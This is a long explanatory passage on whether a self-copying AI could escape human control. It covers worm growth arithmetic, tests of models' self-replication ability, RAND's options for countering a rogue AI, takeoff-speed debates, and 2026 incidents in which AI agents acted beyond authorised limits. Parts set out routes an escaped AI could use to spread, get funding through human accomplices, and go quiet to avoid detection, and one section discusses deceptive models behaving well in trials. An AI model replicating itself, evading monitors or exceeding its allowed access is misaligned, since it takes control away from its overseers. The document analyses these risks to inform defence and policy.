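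A landowner in Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for hunting in 1859, and within about seventy years their descendants had spread over most of Australia. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long to keep them out, but rabbits had crossed its route before workers finished it in 1907. Farmers could outwit rabbits, but that didn't help much because other rabbits soon replaced the ones they shot.

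Davis was more cautious about self-copying robots than many people who fear superintelligence. He said they assume such robots will exist and try to design them safely, whereas he thought researchers shouldn't build them at all. A self-copying robot needs metal, motors and a place to assemble each copy, but software can spread much faster because the computers it needs are already running.

### Finding every copy

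Catching a fugitive ends his escape, but if engineers delete one copy of an escaped AI, every other copy can carry on and make more. American police recapture more than 91 per cent of escapees within a year, but even that success rate would not be enough to contain an AI. If engineers deleted 91 per cent of its copies and the rest kept doubling, the AI would be back to its original number of copies after about three and a half doublings.

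The searchers also wouldn't know when they had found every copy, because nobody keeps a list of the copies an AI makes without permission. A copy that isn't running uses no noticeable electricity and sends no messages, but somebody can start it again years later.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose *N*₀ copies exist at the start and the number doubles every *T* hours. After *t* hours, the number of copies is

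*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If the number of copies doubles every day and people take seven days to respond, one copy becomes 2⁷ = 128, which a security team might still be able to deal with. If the number doubles every hour, seven days allow 168 doublings, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰ copies, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. In practice the program would run out of computers long before then.

| Doubling time | Time from one copy to about 1,000 | Time from one copy to about a million |
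|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 37 minutes | About 6 hours | About 12 hours |
| 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | Under 3 minutes |

The last two doubling times are those of Code Red and Slammer, two programs that spread across the internet in 2001 and 2003.

A quicker response helps far more against copying than against fast thinking. Halving the response time halves the thinking an AI can do before anyone acts. But if an AI starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles daily, cutting the response time from seven days to three and a half reduces the total from 128 to about 11.

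The number of copies falls only if people remove them faster than the copies make new ones. Suppose the number would double each day if nobody interfered. If people delete half the copies at the end of each day, the number stays the same. If they delete 40 per cent, it grows by 20 per cent a day, and if they delete 60 per cent, it shrinks by 20 per cent a day. Even when deleting 60 per cent a day, they would need about a month to clear 1,000 copies.

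Epidemiologists use a similar calculation for infections when they estimate how many new cases each case causes, on average, before it ends. If a copy makes one new copy every two days and survives for five days, it makes 2.5 copies on average, and the number of copies grows. If people find it after one day, it makes only 0.5 on average, and the copies eventually die out. Defenders therefore don't have to block every attempt, as long as they keep the average below one by making copying fail more often, finding copies sooner, or both.

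### Running out of machines

If only *K* machines can run the program, and copies try machines at random, more and more attempts reach a machine that already has a copy. Growth slows, and the number approaches *K* along what mathematicians call a logistic curve:

*N* = *K* / [1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)]

For example, suppose one copy starts spreading among 10,000 suitable machines, and the number at first doubles every hour.

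| Hours | Copies with unlimited machines | Copies with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 |

The ceiling makes little difference for the first ten hours, so it gives people almost no extra time while there are still few copies to remove. It mainly limits the final number of copies. With 100,000 machines, that number would be ten times as large, but the copies would need only about three more hours to fill the machines.

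### Slammer and Code Red

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes the fastest one seen until then. Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft database software shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on 25 January 2003. The program was 376 bytes long, about as much text as a short paragraph, and it could not plan or learn.

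CAIDA (2003), an internet research group in San Diego, estimated that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. One machine becomes 75,000 after about 16 doublings, which would take less than two and a half minutes at that rate. But the worm slowed down after about three minutes, before it ran out of machines to infect, because its copies were competing for network capacity.

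Code Red was much slower than Slammer but probably infected more computers. Its doubling time was 37 minutes, about 260 times as long as Slammer's. Code Red had to wait for each machine it contacted to reply, whereas Slammer sent a single short message and moved on. Even so, CAIDA counted more than 359,000 machines infected with Code Red in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. A worm's speed therefore determines how long people have to respond, but it does not reliably predict how many machines they will have to clean.

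People responded to Slammer quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many networks were blocking its messages, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. The blocking relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Microsoft had released a repair the previous summer, and computers whose owners had installed it were immune however fast Slammer spread.

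Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, yet its traffic led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble at an emergency call centre in Washington state. Removing it was fairly easy, since administrators could restart the server, install the repair or close the channel, according to an expert quoted by IT World Canada. Finding all the copies was harder. Mistakes in Slammer's code meant that some copies never contacted the networks where researchers were listening, so the count of 75,000 is a minimum. About 43 per cent of the infected machines that researchers saw were in the United States, 12 per cent were in South Korea and the rest were spread over many countries, so no single government could order all their owners to switch them off.

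Moore and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, a worm that spreads for ten minutes and then goes quiet. People might need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines. Slammer was detectable because it kept sending messages after there were no machines left for it to infect.

### Why a large AI is harder to copy

A terabyte model file is more than two billion times the size of Slammer. Sending it over a gigabit-per-second connection, which is fast for most offices, would take over two hours. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who thought that sending even 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. A company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing, but many companies monitor theirs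 badly.

Slammer could also run on an ordinary office server, whereas a leading AI model needs several specialised chips working together. A server with eight of them can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 such servers would draw 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. A new building using that much power is hard to hide. Copies running inside a busy data centre would be less obvious, because it already uses a lot of electricity, but they would take capacity from paying customers, who might notice.

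Somebody also has to pay for the machines, unless the AI steals the computing time. Suppose an eight-chip server costs $20 an hour to rent, so a thousand servers cost $480,000 a day. If each server runs 50 sessions at once, a session needs to earn only 40 cents an hour to cover the rent. An agent that can do useful office work might earn that much, so cost alone is a weak barrier against a capable model.

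For an AI that is trying to copy itself, getting money and opening accounts may be harder than the technical work. Banks check who their customers are, and cloud companies can do the same before they rent out large numbers of chips. These checks can block an AI that can't pass them by itself, although one human accomplice may be enough to get past them. But if the accomplice's account pays for every copy, closing that account could stop them all.

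### How many copies could run?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could be dangerous through numbers alone, even if no copy were cleverer than a person. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

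The estimate comes from dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy needs in a year. For example, if training took 10³⁰ calculations and a copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, that much computation would run about 300 million copies for a year. If training took a thousandth as much, it would run about 300,000. Karnofsky's figure was a 2022 projection about a future system, so it depends heavily on how large that system's training run would be.

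Counting existing chips gives another rough figure. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to very roughly 15 million of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. If a leading model needs eight H100s to run 50 sessions at once, all the chips together could run about 90 million. The figure of 50 is an assumption and could easily be several times too high or too low. An escaped AI would get only a small share of the chips, but even 1 per cent could run about 900,000 sessions.

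Karnofsky's argument applies most directly to copies that a developer runs deliberately. These copies don't have to spread through a network or steal computing time, because the developer has already given them machines. Developers and their customers start enormous numbers of sessions every day. Those sessions would pose the kind of danger Karnofsky feared only if many of them worked together against people, as about 700 agents did on a much smaller scale in July 2026.

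### What tests have measured

Researchers have tested some of the abilities an AI would need to spread by itself, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the institute's 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

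AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests were simplified, and the models did best at early stages such as getting money and computing time. They struggled to install themselves on a new machine and to keep their access to it. In a real attempt, they would also have to complete every stage unnoticed. An AI that succeeded at each of six steps 60 per cent of the time would complete all six less than 5 per cent of the time. It could keep trying, but each failure might alert somebody.

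A model may also have these abilities without using them unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

Later results, from a different test, are higher. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the security lab Palisade Research reported in May 2026 that leading models' success rate at making a working copy on another computer had risen from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. The computers had weak defences and the researchers told the models which ones to target, so Palisade treats the result as an upper limit.

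Palisade also built a simulator that chains such copies together. In one simulation, 13,000 copies appeared within twelve hours, which implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes, not far from Code Red's. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of suitable machines, so growth never slows. The model doing the copying also didn't copy itself. Its developer keeps its weights private, so the researchers had it install a public model instead.

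### Small models on cheap devices

The large size of leading models gives less protection if a small model can spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In 2019, Davis told AI Impacts that one of his particular worries was the poor security of internet-connected devices, which he considered far more urgent than superintelligence.

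In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with nine billion weights got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps needed for copying but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

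How close this comes to real self-copying is disputed. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the model controlling the experiments ran on another machine. If so, the cheap devices were not yet supporting a replicator that could survive without outside help. The forecast also assumes that small models will improve as quickly at this task as they have at others.

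Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double in number. If it took three days, one copy would become about five in a week and about a thousand in a month. That is slow enough for people to respond if they know about it. But few people inspect the software in household devices such as ovens, and the devices may belong to thousands of strangers with no technical staff. Nobody could shut down all the copies from one central point.

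A model small enough to run on a television box is slow and much less capable than the leading models. It might be a lasting nuisance, like the rabbits, without being able to plan anything very harmful. The most capable models need hardware that is much easier for defenders to locate. This trade-off currently helps defenders, but their advantage shrinks each time developers fit more ability into a smaller model.

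### After an AI has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what people could do if they failed to stop an AI early. He assumed that the AI was spreading around the world, or was about to, and that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. He examined three options that could have a global effect and the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself.

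One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings, perhaps especially the large computing facilities that would be the main targets, weaken the pulses. Nobody can know without trying it how much equipment would fail. The pulses could also wreck the electricity grids that people would need to fight the AI and stay alive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

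The second option is to shut down the internet. Governments could try to disrupt the system that routes traffic, disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchanges. Vermeer considers the directory the more manageable target, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its main servers are headquartered in the United States. But the directory exists mostly for human convenience, and an AI could store the numerical addresses or use them directly. The physical network has too many alternative routes for anyone to disconnect it completely in time.

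Successfully shutting down the internet would seriously harm finance, public safety and other services that depend on it. It would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to find and delete them without the internet to coordinate the search.

The third option is to release other programs against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing capacity the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would look for its copies and delete them. Australia tried something similar in 1950, when scientists released a virus that killed most of the rabbits. The survivors passed on their resistance, and rabbits are still a pest. People may also lose control of a self-copying program released against an AI.

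Restrictions that keep a hunter program under human control might make it too weak to defeat an AI without such restrictions. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the escaped AI might have to gather computing power from many scattered machines. Vermeer thinks hunter programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective way to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, researching better tools and, above all, preventing such a spread. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres, which may be enough while the AI is still at a few known sites.

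People would have to recognise the outbreak while it was still small. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. If ten copies were doubling every day, there would be 1,280 after a week spent on that question.

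## Speed of progress, and whether institutions can keep up

A guard can check an agent that acts once a minute, but next year's agent may act every second, and the one after that may find a way around the check. People who design restraints therefore need time to update them. The argument from prisons rests on the assumption that AI will arrive gradually enough to give them that time.

### From rat to Einstein

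Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*, explained gradual and fast takeoff with an invented scale of intelligence. In his first version, a rat scores 10, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Machines start at the level of a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year. People would have decades of warning before a machine reached average human ability, and another fifty years before one matched Einstein.

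Alexander then argued that this spacing was probably wrong. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first ratlike animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation and needed no evolution. His second scale therefore places all humans within a few points of each other near the top.

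| Level | Score on the first scale | Year machines reach it | Score on the second scale | Year machines reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average person | 100 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |

Alexander's own dates for the first scale are five years later from the chimpanzee onward, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic.

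Machines improve by two points a year on both scales. But on the second, they go from an average mind to Einstein in one year, and five years later they are as far above Einstein as he was above the village idiot. So even someone who measures steady progress accurately may be surprised by how quickly machines pass through the human range.

Something similar happened with the board game Go. In 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

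A takeoff lasting days or weeks would require progress itself to speed up. Alexander imagines an AI that works on improving AI. It makes its first breakthrough after nine days, and his dates imply that each wait is about 10 per cent shorter than the last. The total time is then

9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

If it starts on 1 January, it makes about one breakthrough a day by 20 March. By the end of March the formula gives infinitely many, though Alexander expects some physical limit to prevent this.

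The calculation assumes that each breakthrough is no harder than the one before. If each needs 11 per cent more work, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and the AI keeps making one breakthrough every nine days. If each needs 20 per cent more, progress slows down. Nobody knows the true figure for AI research.

### The case for muddling through

If takeoff takes years, the first failures should come from systems too weak to do lasting harm. Engineers can then find the cause and fix the restraints before stronger systems arrive. Defenders will also have their own AIs, probably about as capable as the ones they face.

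Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They expect AI's effects to take decades too, because after a new method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, customers have to adopt it, and companies and laws have to adapt.

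They support this with about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the disease.

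Adoption is also slower than it looks. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The AI figures are two years old, so they are better evidence of the general pattern than of current use.

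Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that greater capability must bring greater power. They write that people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping power from a capable AI, and so concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power.

Most of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor propose would be familiar to a bank manager. Auditors examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring programs alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers stop it at a preset threshold. Under the rule of "least privilege", each system gets only the access its task requires. Designers make its actions reversible where they can, and use simpler, more reliable programs to supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to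 approve every action, because either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

They expect market forces to encourage much of this, with regulation filling the gaps. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media went differently, because harm is much harder to trace to a product there than after a car crash. Harm from an agent that quietly misuses its access to company files would probably be hard to trace too.

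They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since people often give to charity willingly.

### What the authors have since conceded

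In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, had led readers to agree with them. Their argument depends on the long series of steps between a capability and its effects, so a single product is little evidence for or against it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) narrows the argument considerably. It points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse, and safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. The paper recommends that governments invest in "resilience", the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their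 own software. It opposes strict limits on who may have powerful models, because rivals can match the leading ones within months. But it acknowledges that government action on resilience has been "underwhelming", and attributes this partly to the number of American officials and agencies who have to cooperate.

Narayanan (July 2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement by AI could cause. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

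An AI that escapes control doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Slow diffusion may limit how many systems have access to bank accounts and power grids, but it doesn't slow a system that already has access. If the framework holds only if there is no discontinuity, it can't be used to show that there won't be one.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly, that there are limits on its speed, and that control is enough without safe goals. Companies have already connected agents to email, files and payment accounts, which supports the first objection, at least for office work. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could differ in kind from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually, at least at first. Something that spreads gradually can also still be impossible to stop, as Australian farmers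 found with rabbits.

### If good behaviour is a strategy

Nesov's 2010 objection applies here too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company will let an AI make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. In their example, if a robot is told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and steals them, the company will shut it down and redesign it.

This should catch a clumsy or overly literal AI, but a deceptive one would behave well in the same trials and so get more access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a model's internal workings, use other AIs to look for deception, and put further protections outside the model.

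The outside protections are the best part of this answer, because a spending limit restricts a deceptive agent just as much as an honest one. But companies tend to raise the limit for an agent with a good record, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the normal route to adoption. So their answer works only if companies keep some limits in place no matter how well the agent has behaved.

### Losing control without an escape

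*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever deceives anyone. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers and customers, so both have had to give people some of what they want. That pressure weakens if AI does most of the work.

AI could replace people throughout companies and governments without anyone planning it. An employer replaces its accounts department because software is cheaper, and a government automates its benefits office because claims go through faster. Those who refuse fall behind competitors who don't. These changes can also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on influencing governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes. A check for escapes, like a prison headcount, would not detect any of this because no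 AI would have escaped.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish permanent loss of control from ordinary delegation. People who hand work to machines may still be able to overrule them, replace them or change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to do any of these. Organisations can monitor this as they delegate, for example by checking whether their staff could still do the work by hand. They would need to check long before an emergency, while they could still tolerate an outage.

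Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI, because badly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. That is a reasonable reply to the fear that companies will lose control of their AI, but it doesn't address Kulveit's point, because a company could control its AI perfectly and still need the public much less.

A better reply is that voters can respond if the change takes decades. They could tax the profits, spread ownership more widely or require essential services to keep human staff. Pensioners have a great deal of influence in democracies, although most no longer work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

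### How short can "gradual" be?

A takeoff of three years counts as gradual, but much of government works more slowly than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Its estimate starts with two trends:

1. The cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year.
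2. The computing power available to run AIs grows about 2.5-fold a year.
3. Together, these allow the number of AI researchers to grow about 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 per cent.

If AIs and humans each contributed one unit of research effort this year, next year the AIs would contribute 25 and the humans 1.04, so the total would rise about thirteenfold. Progress would speed up by less, because many experiments can't be hurried. Even on the paper's account, drug development would speed up much less than mathematics or computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that society won't and shouldn't allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people and institutions.

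Uneven progress is a problem for institutions because human decisions are among the things that don't speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment in which the past century runs ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If technology sped up tenfold and people didn't, it would be as if politicians were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

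AI advisers could help by summarising evidence or drafting rules, as the paper acknowledges. But legislators still have to understand a proposal, debate it and vote on it.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the race between AI and its keepers as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

*G* is the gap between what AI systems can do at time *t* and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. It widens if AI capabilities grow faster than that capacity. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate *G*. Safeguards may also remain adequate while the gap widens, or be inadequate while it stays the same. It is easier to measure how long AI capabilities and human oversight each take to change.

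### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, the group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do them. They give these tasks to AI models and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call its "50 per cent time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

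METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which changes the doubling time only slightly.

| Period or source | Doubling time | Growth in the horizon over a year |
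|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | About 4 months | About 8 times |

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. The fastest estimate uses the fewest months of data, so a few unusually good models can change it a lot.

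METR's measure has also reached its limit. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's chart therefore can't show whether progress has sped up since then. The horizon is based on success half the time, which is far too low a rate for work such as paying invoices without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tasks easiest to score are often the least like professional work.

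The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so the pace has changed little since. The scale has no natural zero, so a score twice as high would not mean that a model is twice as capable.

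Progress on this index sped up once and then held fairly steady, whereas Alexander's self-improving AI keeps accelerating until it reaches a physical limit. But his two scales show that even a steady trend may give little warning of when AI will pass through the human range.

Evidence about AI self-improvement is mixed. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of essays, lists one from August 2026 on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic based the figure on ratings by its own models, so it needs independent confirmation.

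### How fast the law changes

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on those models began only in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, AI models' time horizon would have grown about 900-fold in those years.

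Other parts of the Act will take longer. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes an amendment that delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so some will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

Illinois has a shorter timetable. Its governor signed a law in 2026 that requires audits from 2028, at least a year later. If time horizons double every four months, they will double at least three times in that gap, and auditors may face systems with time horizons at least eight times as long as legislators had in mind. The delay does give companies and auditors time they need to prepare.

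A slow legislature matters most when a law names particular capabilities or tests. A rule that two people must approve a large payment needs no revision when the time horizon doubles, and a law against fraud still applies when someone commits it with a better model. But rules about which dangerous abilities an auditor should look for may need to change every few months. Legislators could leave these details to a regulator if it has enough expert staff to keep up.

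### Learning from failure, July to October 2026

The months after the Hugging Face attack tested whether people correct restraints once a failure is visible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes earlier warnings from exercises in April and June 2025, which simulated a loss of control at an AI company. Monitoring and response already lagged well behind what the models could do.

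Some responses were quick. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two AI companies besides OpenAI, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. OpenAI let three safety researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate for six days, and they published a 91-page report in August. But the newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had not been obliged to make so much detail public. By contrast, New York's inspector general didn't need the prison's permission to investigate the escape at Dannemora.

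The attack also showed that defenders can't always rely on having capable AIs of their own, because they may not be allowed to use them. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face couldn't use the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models to defend itself, and turned to Chinese ones. More than 40 companies and other organisations then joined an alliance, launched by the chip maker Nvidia, to develop open security tools. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI can leave defenders worse equipped.

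OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and put a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it lifted on 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, but neither company could take the other two steps alone.

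Eight days later, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

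That month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

| Response | When | Legally binding? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Announced 18 August | No | Ended after two weeks |
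| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | Disclosed 31 August | No | Lasted several weeks |
| Pledges to admit outside evaluators | From 12 September | No | Depend on the companies |
| OpenAI's second pause | By 25 September | No | Training resumed on 1 October |
| US–China incident channel | Announced 25 September | No | Next exchange due by November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Reported 28 September | No | OpenAI may reverse it |
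| White House accord | 29 September | No | Depends on the companies and Trump's overseer |

All of these responses came within about eleven weeks of the attack, but none was binding. The binding measures are slower. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits start at least a year later. The European amendment postponing duties for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July, two weeks after the attack, but legislators had negotiated it beforehand.

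The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a later account of the second pause, which lasted no more than eleven days. OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

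One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so users went without the fix for months. AI can speed up the search for flaws without speeding up the routine work of getting fixes to users.

OpenAI seems to have learned to respond faster. In July it needed a week after the attack ended to identify the agents as its own, while in September it took at most five days to pause work on its most capable models. But the September failure began with a configuration error, two months after Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach outside organisations.

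Companies can also abandon voluntary restraint when it would slow them down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it did so to avoid slowing down. OpenAI itself decided when to end its September pause.

Regulators can sometimes make binding rules quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the first automatic trading pauses for individual stocks a month after the Flash Crash of 2010. It could act that fast because it already had authority over the exchanges, and the exchanges could already halt trading. No American regulator has comparable authority over how AI companies train and test their models.
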